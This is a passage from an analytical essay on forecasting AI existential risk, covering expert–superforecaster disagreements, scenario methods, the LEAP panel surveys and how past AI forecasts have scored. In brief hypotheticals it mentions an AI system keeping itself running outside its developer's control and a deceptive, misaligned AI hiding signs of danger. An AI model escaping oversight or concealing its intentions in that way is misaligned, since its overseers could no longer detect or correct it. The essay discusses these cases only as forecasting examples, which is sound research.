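| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

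Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups expect similar total harm but at different times. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (88% for the concerned and 90% for the skeptics). But the median date they gave for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the skeptics. Skeptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

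The groups agree less than they seem to. Counting more kinds of outcome greatly narrowed the gap between their forecasts, even without the extra centuries. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the skeptics', but for the six outcomes before 2100 it was less than five times. The groups also worried about different outcomes. The skeptics' medians for the three kinds of extinction by 2100 add up to less than 0.1%, while those for very low well-being add up to 6.5%. The concerned group's medians add up to 15.5% for extinction and only 3% for very low well-being. The survey had no question about extinction alone over 1,000 years, so nobody knows whether the groups agree about that.

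### What counts as evidence

The fourth explanation is that the groups reason differently about the future in general. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and thought many things had to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants started from the many species that have disappeared since humans arrived and thought many things had to go right for humanity to survive. Both groups were wary of predictions that depend on a long chain of events, but they applied that doubt to opposite outcomes. Blake told an opponent that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory," unless the theory has a firm basis in something like mathematics.

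Answers to the question about alignment researchers support this explanation. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered it would not change their estimates at all if those researchers became much less worried. Yet the most informative question for the skeptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Such answers can be reasonable, because if people whose judgment you trust change their minds, they have probably seen evidence that would persuade you too.

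Still, the researchers did not set out to measure worldviews, and they based this explanation partly on what participants wrote and said. Nearly all the skeptics were superforecasters, and none of the concerned group were recruited as superforecasters, so the study cannot separate the effects of worldview from those of training, profession or social circle. A similar study of a dispute unrelated to AI could show whether the same people divide in the same way.

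### Looking for better questions

Perhaps the participants failed to find the best cruxes. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a more systematic way to find them in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. Each person estimated the chance of extinction by AI by 2100, using the XPT's threshold for extinction, then named events that would substantially change the estimate. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, either overall or given an earlier event in the tree. For example, a tree might branch first on whether AI seeks power by 2050 and then, if it does, on whether people manage to contain it.

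The researchers turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters rated how much they would learn from the answers. The researchers compared 13 of these questions with the 10 most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference. Among questions due between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

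The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. It scored 6.3% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. Another highly informative question was whether AI systems would exclude many people in a country from ordinary life by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of 1% of the population for over a year or keeping 5% of voters from voting in a national election.

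The ninefold improvement is over a weak baseline, because people who write questions for forecasting platforms are not usually trying to shed light on extinction. Even the best new question removed less than a tenth of the superforecasters' uncertainty. Superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, while experts put more weight on advanced capabilities and on whether anyone had aligned an AI. McCaslin and colleagues warn that their experts were all highly concerned and their superforecasters relatively skeptical, so the difference may reflect prior beliefs instead of expertise. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the *Conditional Trees* series (2024) lets anyone forecast four of the most informative questions and say how each would affect their estimate of extinction risk.

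### Disagreements about timing

In their 2026 report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues trace disagreement about the arrival of AGI to three cruxes. The capability crux is whether developers can reach AGI by giving existing methods more computing power and data, or will need fundamentally new methods. The diffusion crux is how quickly new capabilities will change the economy, given delays from regulation, manufacturing and reorganizing work. The takeoff crux is how fast AI will improve as it approaches and passes human level.

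These cruxes are mainly about timing. If someone thinks AGI has a 1% chance of causing extinction once it exists, becoming certain that it will arrive next year can't raise their forecast of AGI-caused extinction above 1%. To go higher, they would have to change their mind about its goals, its ability to kill everyone or people's ability to stop it. Resolving the capability crux would have done little to bring the 2023 groups' forecasts closer, because both groups already agreed that very capable AI would probably exist by 2100.

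Different views about how quickly AI will advance and spread come closer to explaining the disagreement. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 without deploying it widely, while the median concerned participant gave 4%. James, a skeptic, said his view would be substantially different if the question covered the 22nd to 24th centuries, because AI would need time to become powerful, then misaligned, then lethal. A fast takeoff could fit those steps into this century, so for skeptics like him, evidence about takeoff speed would also bear on the risk of extinction by 2100.

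### Would scenarios help?

A percentage does not show which scenario a forecaster has in mind. If unstated assumptions cause some of the disagreement, writing out the scenarios might reduce it. A few cases in the 2023 study support this.

One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. If it did, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried about AI, eight would become less worried and four would not change. Vincent, who was in the concerned group, would put the risk from AI at 60% if the growth happened and 14% if it didn't, because such growth would mean AI was powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella, in the same group, would put it at 1% if the growth happened and 20% if it didn't. She pointed out that the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so the growth would show that people had learned to control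 very powerful systems. A scenario that specified who controlled the AI would have revealed that the two were imagining different situations.

The evaluator's finding produced an even odder result: it would leave a skeptic more worried than a concerned participant. Gus, the skeptic, would go from 0.5% to 5% because he saw the finding as a step toward independent systems that are hard to control. Ume, the concerned participant, would go from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a dangerous AI would either hide such abilities or use them, so one that openly demonstrated them would probably be aligned. Readers could not learn this reasoning from the forecasts alone, but a short scenario from each forecaster would explain it.

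These cases show that scenarios could make forecasters' reasoning clearer, especially within a group and when a question is badly worded. They are weaker evidence that scenarios would resolve the disagreement between the groups. Participants could already state each other's arguments, and many skeptics distrusted theoretical stories of disaster on principle. A more detailed story would give these skeptics more steps to doubt. People can also agree on what the steps of a scenario are and still disagree about how likely each one is, just as researchers who study AI risk disagree about which path to catastrophe is most likely.

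The study did not test the idea directly, and the researchers list the role of such stories as a question for future work. A fair test would randomly assign some pairs of opponents to write out their scenarios before forecasting and others to exchange only arguments and numbers. If the scenario writers' estimates moved closer together, hidden assumptions were part of the problem. Writing scenarios might instead only help opponents explain why they disagree.

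## What happens when a scenario is given a probability

Asking opponents to write out their scenarios before they forecast could also mislead them, because people often find a detailed story more believable than a bare claim. But every future in which A, B and C all happen is also one in which A happens, so a story made of all three can't be more likely than A alone, or than any other part of it.

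### The conjunction rule

In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Averaging the likelihoods of two conditions, as Kilian and colleagues did, breaks this rule.

The rule limits the probability of the whole story, but its ending can be more likely because other stories can end the same way. A hundred mutually exclusive stories that end in extinction, each with a probability of 0.1%, would together make extinction 10% likely. Someone can therefore be almost certain that *AI 2027* is wrong in its details and still be very worried about extinction.

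Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether people follow the rule in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known experiment, they described a fictional woman, Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% of participants chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

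Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. At a forecasting conference in 1982, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, so the forecasters judged both events together more than three times as likely as one of them.

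Each forecaster in this second experiment saw only one version, so none of them was inconsistent. The first group may not have thought of an invasion as a cause, in which case its estimate was too low. Someone who reads an extinction scenario can likewise reasonably raise their estimate of extinction if the scenario describes a route they had overlooked. It would be a mistake, however, to then consider that route more likely than extinction by any route.

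Critics such as the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argue that some of the error comes from language, since "probable" can mean "plausible" in everyday speech. Tversky and Kahneman found that fewer people broke the rule when asked how many people out of 100 fitted a description than when asked for percentages. In one comparison, the share who broke it fell from 65% to 25%. A forecaster who is unsure about a scenario could similarly ask in how many of 1,000 possible futures each part of it happens.

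### Imagining several futures

Adding detail to a story can inflate the probability people give it, and splitting an outcome into several stories can inflate the total probability they give the outcome. Tversky and Derek Koehler showed the second effect in 1994 by asking people about causes of death in the United States. One group put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58%. Another group estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and gave 22%, 18% and 33%. These add up to 73%, which is higher because naming the causes brought more of them to mind.

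Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports the same effect among political experts. Tetlock asked specialists to imagine different futures for Canada, where Quebec might secede, and for Japan, and then to estimate how likely each was. The futures for each country excluded one another and covered every possibility, so their probabilities should have totaled 100%. After working through the scenarios, many experts gave totals well above that. The effect was stronger among the "foxes," who draw on many ideas and readily change their minds, than among the "hedgehogs," who explain most things by one big idea. Foxes were the better forecasters in the rest of Tetlock's research, but their openness seems to have made it easier for them to find too many futures plausible.

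Scenarios can also help a forecaster who is too sure of a single future. Paul Schoemaker, a researcher on business strategy, reported in 1993 that people who worked through several scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities. He argued that scenario planning uses one bias to counter another, because vivid stories make neglected futures easier to believe and so reduce overconfidence.

Both findings can be true. Suppose an analyst gives a 70% chance that people will keep control of AI, 15% that they will lose it and survive, and 15% that they will go extinct. After reading a scenario for each of the last two outcomes, the analyst raises both to 40% but leaves the first at 70%. The total is now 150%. Dividing each number by 1.5 gives 47%, 27% and 27%, so the analyst's confidence in continued control has fallen by 23 points. The forecast has improved if 70% was overconfident, but if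 70% was about right, the forecast is now worse and rescaling has only hidden the problem. A set of scenarios that describes several disasters in detail and survival in one line would push estimates toward disaster in the same way.

### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate researchers have already argued about whether scenarios should have probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. The writing team, led by Nebojsa Nakicenovic, deliberately gave none of them a probability. The IPCC's 2001 assessment used these scenarios to project warming of between 1.4°C and 5.8°C by 2100.

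Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* that year. He argued that officials who manage a risk need to know how likely the damage is as well as how bad it could be, and that if experts do not estimate the probabilities, readers will supply their own. For example, someone might treat every temperature in the IPCC's range of 1.4 to 5.8°C as equally likely. The chance of more than 3.5°C of warming would then be (5.8 − 3.5)/(5.8 − 1.4), or 52%, a number that no climate scientist had proposed.

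Nakicenovic replied in the same journal with Arnulf Grübler, who had worked on the scenarios. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated measurements, which nobody can make of the world's future population, technology and politics. Emissions also depend on what people choose to do, including how they respond to the scenarios. They feared that expert guesses presented as probabilities would hide this uncertainty.

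As Schneider predicted, many readers assumed a probability for a later high-emissions scenario that was published without one. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* that many people were treating it as "business as usual," although its purpose was to explore an unlikely, high-risk future.

The argument about choice is harder to answer, but how much it matters depends on the reader. A government deciding whether to tax carbon shouldn't treat its own decision as a matter of chance. But a coastal town deciding how high to build a sea wall has almost no influence over global emissions, so it needs to know which emissions levels are likely. Similarly, the American and Chinese governments could use forecasts of what AI would do with and without a treaty, while a small country that can only prepare for the result also needs to know how likely they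 are to sign one. Conditional forecasts therefore answer part of Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection, although the numbers are still expert judgments.

### LEAP's three scenarios for 2030

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025, did attach numbers to scenarios. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report the results of its first three surveys. The panel consisted of 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. One question described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. The descriptions cover what AI can do cheaply and reliably, whether or not people have adopted it:

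| Scenario | Research | Freelance software work | Household robots | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI helps, but rarely solves hard problems in new ways | AI can do about half of the jobs that take an expert eight hours | They load a dishwasher slowly in some homes | 28% |
| Moderate | Automated laboratories make rapid but not revolutionary advances | AI can do almost all jobs of up to five days | They do it in any American home as fast as most people | 49% |
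| Rapid | AI compresses years of research into months or less | No human outperforms AI | They work in any home in the world and can fix the plumbing | 23% |

The survey asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The institute plans to ask the panel in December 2030 and score the forecasts against its answers. On average, the experts predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario. The first release of the paper instead described this as the average expert seeing a "23% chance" that the world would most closely match that scenario.

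A share of votes and a probability are different quantities. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure the candidate will win. Similarly, a panelist could be nearly certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" and that most will choose something else.

Suppose an expert sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the expert thinks 90 of 100 panelists will recognize it and say "rapid." If it doesn't, 10 will say "rapid" anyway. The expert's beliefs then give different answers to similar questions:

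| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 20% |
| How likely is it that most panelists will say "rapid"? | 20% |
| What share will say "rapid," on average over the possible futures? | 26% |
| What is the median share? | 10% |

The 26% is a weighted average, 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%. It is an odd prediction because the expert is sure that the real share will be either 90% or 10%. The median is 10% because the expert gives that result an 80% chance.

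Titotal, the blogger who had criticized the *AI 2027* timing model, pointed out in an analysis of the LEAP question that the best answer depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty is the square of the error, this expert's average penalty is 1,024 points for an answer of 26 and 1,280 for an answer of 10, so 26 is better. If the penalty is the size of the error, the averages are 25.6 and 16, so 10 is better. According to titotal, LEAP used squared errors. Few people would work this out during a long survey.

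A reader can work out the forecaster's probability from the predicted share only by knowing how the forecaster expects the panel to answer in each case. If the forecaster expects a share *a* of the panel to say "rapid" after rapid progress and a share *b* to say so otherwise, a predicted share *s* implies a probability of (*s* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*). With the shares in the example, a prediction of 23% implies a 16% chance of rapid progress. The same prediction implies a 6% chance if the forecaster expects shares of 70% and 20%, and a 38% chance if the forecaster expects 60% and 0%.

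Some panelists may also have answered a different question from the one they were asked. The scenario descriptions ran to more than two pages and did not repeat the question at the end. One superforecaster, David Mathers, told titotal's readers that he had misread it, and titotal suspects that many others gave their own probability of rapid progress instead. The published average may therefore mix answers to different questions.

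### The correction, and the missing options

By December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected its report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, defended the design to titotal. He argued that asking about the panel allows the institute to reward accuracy, and lets panelists predict their colleagues' answers even if nothing would change their own minds. He also thought the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings, which rest on many other questions. titotal accepted this but replied that one number can't separate a forecaster's view of AI from their view of the panel. An answer of 50% could come from someone who expects a reliable panel and is unsure about AI, or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random. titotal suggested asking for the probability directly and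 adding a second question that the institute could score.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected to the choice of scenarios because even the slow one assumes a lot of progress, including household robots, and panelists had no option below it. Someone who expected AI to stagnate would have to count that future as "slow." The post argued that starting the scale that high could also influence what panelists considered normal.

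One of the LEAP researchers replied that "best matching" covers futures beyond both ends of the scale, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Rapid advances in software since then have made the slow scenario look less demanding than the post supposed. The complaint about missing options is still partly justified. Murphy and colleagues' summary described the slow scenario as a plateau near current levels, but the scenario included robots that did not yet exist. A reader of the summary would think that 28% referred to stagnation, when it also covered considerable progress. The institute could test whether the options influenced the answers by giving half the panel a fourth scenario with no progress.

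The researcher did agree that the report should have kept the words "best matching," which are essential because of the conjunction rule. Taken literally, the rapid scenario requires AI that can write a prizewinning novel and run a film studio, cars that are 99.9% safer than human drivers, and robots that repair pipes, among other things. The chance that all of this comes true by 2030 is much lower than the chance that the rapid scenario is the closest of the three. If AI outperforms the best scientists while robots still struggle with a dishwasher, panelists could choose different scenarios because they disagree about which part matters most.

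Later surveys have asked for probabilities. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same scenarios but asked respondents how likely each was to be an expert panel's most common choice. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario 14% and AI experts gave it 16%. Both are below LEAP's 23%, even though respondents had just read LEAP's preliminary results. The new wording may explain some of the difference, but the sample and dates also differed.

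A median date that assumes an event will happen can be misread as the date by which the event has an even chance of happening. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports LEAP panelists' estimates of the chance that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful nonphysical tasks in every mainly nonphysical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert said 80%, and gave 2050 as the median date if it happens. Because that date applies only if the panel agrees, the chance of agreement by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

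### Short-term questions as signposts

*A Better Crystal Ball*, a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article by J. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock, proposed a different way to combine the two methods. They thought scenario planners were good at imagining a range of futures but couldn't tell which one was approaching, while forecasters were accurate about narrow questions that might not matter much. They suggested starting with a set of scenarios and identifying the early signs of each. Forecasters would then answer clusters of short-term questions about those signs. As events settled these questions, planners would learn which scenario the world was moving toward, and the forecasters would be scored.

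For example, suppose an analyst gives a 10% chance to a scenario in which people lose control of AI. The analyst then asks whether, by the end of next year, investigators will find an AI system that has kept itself running outside its developer's control for a month. The analyst thinks this has a 40% chance if the world is on the path to losing control and a 10% chance if it isn't. Finding such a system would raise the scenario's probability to (0.1 × 0.4)/(0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 31%. Not finding one by then would lower it to about 7%.

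The question is informative because the analyst expects different answers in different scenarios. If the chance of a yes were 40% whether or not the scenario occurred, the answer would leave the scenario's probability at 10%, however accurately people forecast it. Questions about faster chips or higher spending on AI may have this weakness, because both developments are about as likely in prosperous futures as in disastrous ones.

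The method also can't distinguish between scenarios until they diverge. The two endings of *AI 2027* share every event until a committee votes on whether to keep using a misaligned system. The answers to questions about earlier events could show whether the world was following the story, but not whether it was heading for the ending in which everyone dies. After the vote, signs of which ending was coming might appear too late, or a deceptive AI might hide them. The forecasters would build a track record on the short-term questions, but the 40% and 10% in the example would still be untested judgments.

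Sarma and colleagues also recommend combining the two methods. They want planners to decide in advance which observable events will make them reconsider. One example is an AI system completing, without human help, software projects that take several weeks. They also want forecasters to estimate how probabilities would change under different policies, because an official can't tell from a forecast of 20% alone whether any government action would lower it.

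### Forecasts inside a scenario

In another hybrid, people assume that a scenario has come true and forecast what follows. Multiplying that forecast by the scenario's probability, as Carlsmith did with his premises, ensures that the result obeys the conjunction rule, even if people's intuitive estimates would break it.

Splitting a forecast this way can also show where people disagree. Suppose Ana gives a 40% chance of rapid progress, with a 10% risk of catastrophe if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Her overall risk is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2, or 5.2%. Ben agrees about both risks but gives rapid progress only a 10% chance, so his total is 2.8%. Carla agrees with Ana about progress but puts the two risks at 0.5% and 0.1%, for a total of 0.26%. Ana and Ben can expect to settle their disagreement by watching how fast AI improves, but Ana and Carla can't, because they disagree only about how risky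 each scenario is.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists and other experts to forecast growth and employment under each scenario. They then calculated how much of the variation in forecasts came from different beliefs about how fast AI will progress and how much from different beliefs about its effects. For long-run outcomes, beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI explained more, so the disagreement about the economy was mostly like Ana and Carla's. Even assuming rapid progress, the median economist expected annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050, while some economic models predict explosive growth.

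Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) applies the same scenarios to deaths. In May and June 2026, LEAP panelists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert's answers were:

| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
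| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The forecast risk is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one for the two later dates, and about twelve times as high for 2030. These figures are for catastrophe, and the published summary gives none for extinction. Slowing AI down might not cut the risk by the same factor, because a panelist who imagines rapid progress may also imagine a race between countries or weak regulation, and some of the extra risk may come from those.

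Mistaking a predicted share for a probability makes only a small difference here. If we ignore the moderate scenario for simplicity, a 20% chance of rapid progress gives an overall risk by 2100 of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. Using the 26% share from the earlier example instead gives 4.1%. The overall risk depends far more on whether we use Ana's view of the risks or Carla's.

### The METR pilot

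In 2025 METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a small study of what happens if AI takes over AI research. They recruited eight experts in AI forecasting or technical AI research, and ten superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029, first without any assumption and then assuming various test results.

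The researchers measured progress by effective compute, which counts both the computing power used to develop a model and improvements in algorithms. If a model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, its effective compute is four times as large. The answer would be yes only if effective compute grew as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. This is a demanding standard because growth compounds. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year to meet it.

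| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The assumption narrowed the gap from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. METR concluded that such a result would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. A similar assumption about projects that take a day had little effect, since many participants already expected AI to pass that test by 2027. Other assumptions left the groups further apart. Assuming a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the participating experts thought acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters were still very doubtful.

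The groups disagreed about what acceleration would do to the world. They forecast four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year. For every event, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the superforecasters' estimates remained very low. As in the 2023 study of skeptics and concerned participants, an observable milestone did little to resolve the larger disagreement.

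With so few participants, one or two people could change these medians considerably. METR warned that some of the averages were fragile because individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and that its eight experts were not representative of AI experts in general.

In their written explanations, most of the experts took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. The two groups were therefore partly forecasting the consequences of different scenarios, even though they had read the same condition. Stating in the condition whether AGI existed would have removed the ambiguity but made the condition less likely to be met, and nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition is never met.

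## How earlier forecasts and scenarios have turned out

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction by 2100 yet, but many of the people who made such forecasts also answered questions about the next few years, and some scenario writers dated the early steps in their scenarios. Most of them expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. This helps in judging forecasts of AI progress, but so far it has done little to show whose view of extinction is right.

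### The first 38 answers from the XPT

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, including questions on nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

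On AI, however, the experts did better. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened on three benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
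| Gold-level performance at the olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four outcomes favor the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters'. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each row and multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, so the outcomes would favor the experts' view by about 65 to 1 if they were independent. The real advantage is much smaller, because all four depended on language models improving faster than most people expected. The olympiad result surprised the experts too, as they had given it less than a 10% chance.

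Both groups expected too much of climate technology, and the experts were further off. For 2024, the median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts also expected more of new technology than the superforecasters did on the AI questions, which made their forecasts there more accurate.

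### Why simple rules did well

Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says this is because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and many others were about quantities that change slowly.

Short tournaments reward forecasting a 0% chance of a rare event, even when the true chance is higher. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening each year. In each year without the event, a forecaster who correctly says 2% gets a Brier score of 0.0004, while one who says 0% gets a perfect score of 0. The event has a 94% chance of not happening over three years, so the forecaster who says 0% will usually beat the one who gives the true probability.

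The participants were more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy over individual forecasts by roughly another standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

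### Why accuracy did not predict views on extinction

Participants' accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risk, and one possible reason is luck. A participant's accuracy on 38 questions reflects both skill and chance, and chance weakens any correlation with skill:

observed correlation = true correlation × √*r*

Here *r* is the share of the variation in accuracy scores that comes from lasting skill. If *r* were 0.3 and the true correlation between skill and low estimates of risk were 0.3, the expected correlation between accuracy scores and low estimates would be about 0.16. Among 169 people, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.15. The result therefore rules out a strong link between accuracy scores and views on extinction, but not a moderate link between skill and those views.

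The difference in subject matter is probably a bigger problem. Questions about hydrogen prices or test scores test knowledge of costs and trends. None of the settled questions tested forecasters' judgment of whether people can align very capable systems or whether such a system could reach the last survivors, and a forecast of extinction depends on both.

### How LEAP's panelists changed their minds

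LEAP's panelists have revised some of their forecasts. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, they forecast how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both surveys, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of these respondents, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one level. In the second survey, experts on average gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance.

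The superforecasters came to expect almost as much progress as the experts on this question, and faster progress on others. Their median date for an AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, they expected it in 2047 and the experts in 2050. In 2022 the superforecasters had been more doubtful than the experts about AI progress. If that doubt was the main reason for their low estimates of extinction risk, those estimates should now be rising toward the experts'.

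A larger effect from AI would not necessarily be worse. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

### LEAP's forecasts against events

Some of the panel's forecasts were out of date within weeks. In the spring 2026 survey, panelists forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR would measure by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That was only 18 minutes below the experts' median, with almost eight months of the year left.

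METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models now have a 50% success rate on tasks as long as 27 hours. The panel's question was about 80% success, which gives a shorter horizon. In early 2025 the best public model had a horizon of about an hour at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. If that ratio of four still held, 27 hours at 50% would correspond to nearly seven hours at 80%, about twice the panel's medians for the end of 2026. This conversion is rough, because METR has added harder tasks and the ratio may have changed.

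METR's measurements are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Mythos's three-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 80 minutes to seven hours. This doesn't change how well the panelists predicted METR's published number, but it makes that number a less certain measure of what the model can do.

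AI passed the panel's forecast for a coding benchmark even faster. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A commenter noted that this meant solving five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them. The forecast was still about five years too slow, but the jump in ability was smaller than it looks from the percentages.

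### A Millennium Prize problem, 14 years early

The panel also gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a $1 million prize. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. He developed the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026).

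AI contributed substantially to the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge has said Claude often outpaced him. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its prize, but that decision concerns credit under rules written before such systems existed. OpenAI had already released a solution to another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September.

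The event happening is consistent with a 60% forecast, which gets a Brier score of 0.16, better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. The timing is surprising, because a 60% chance over 15 years, at a constant yearly rate, implies only about an 8% chance by November 2026. Panelists who expected AI to keep improving presumably thought such an early date was even less likely. Forecasts for a single distant deadline don't show whether someone expected the event in 2027 or 2039.

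Others made worse forecasts. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey question about when AI would solve an open problem of this kind, and their median answer was about 2054.

### Benjamin Todd's scorecard

That survey result appears in a wider review by the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own as a LEAP panelist, with what happened by October 2026. Some of the comparisons were:

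| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
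| AI solves a Millennium-type problem | Todd: 7% chance by December 2027 | September 2026 |

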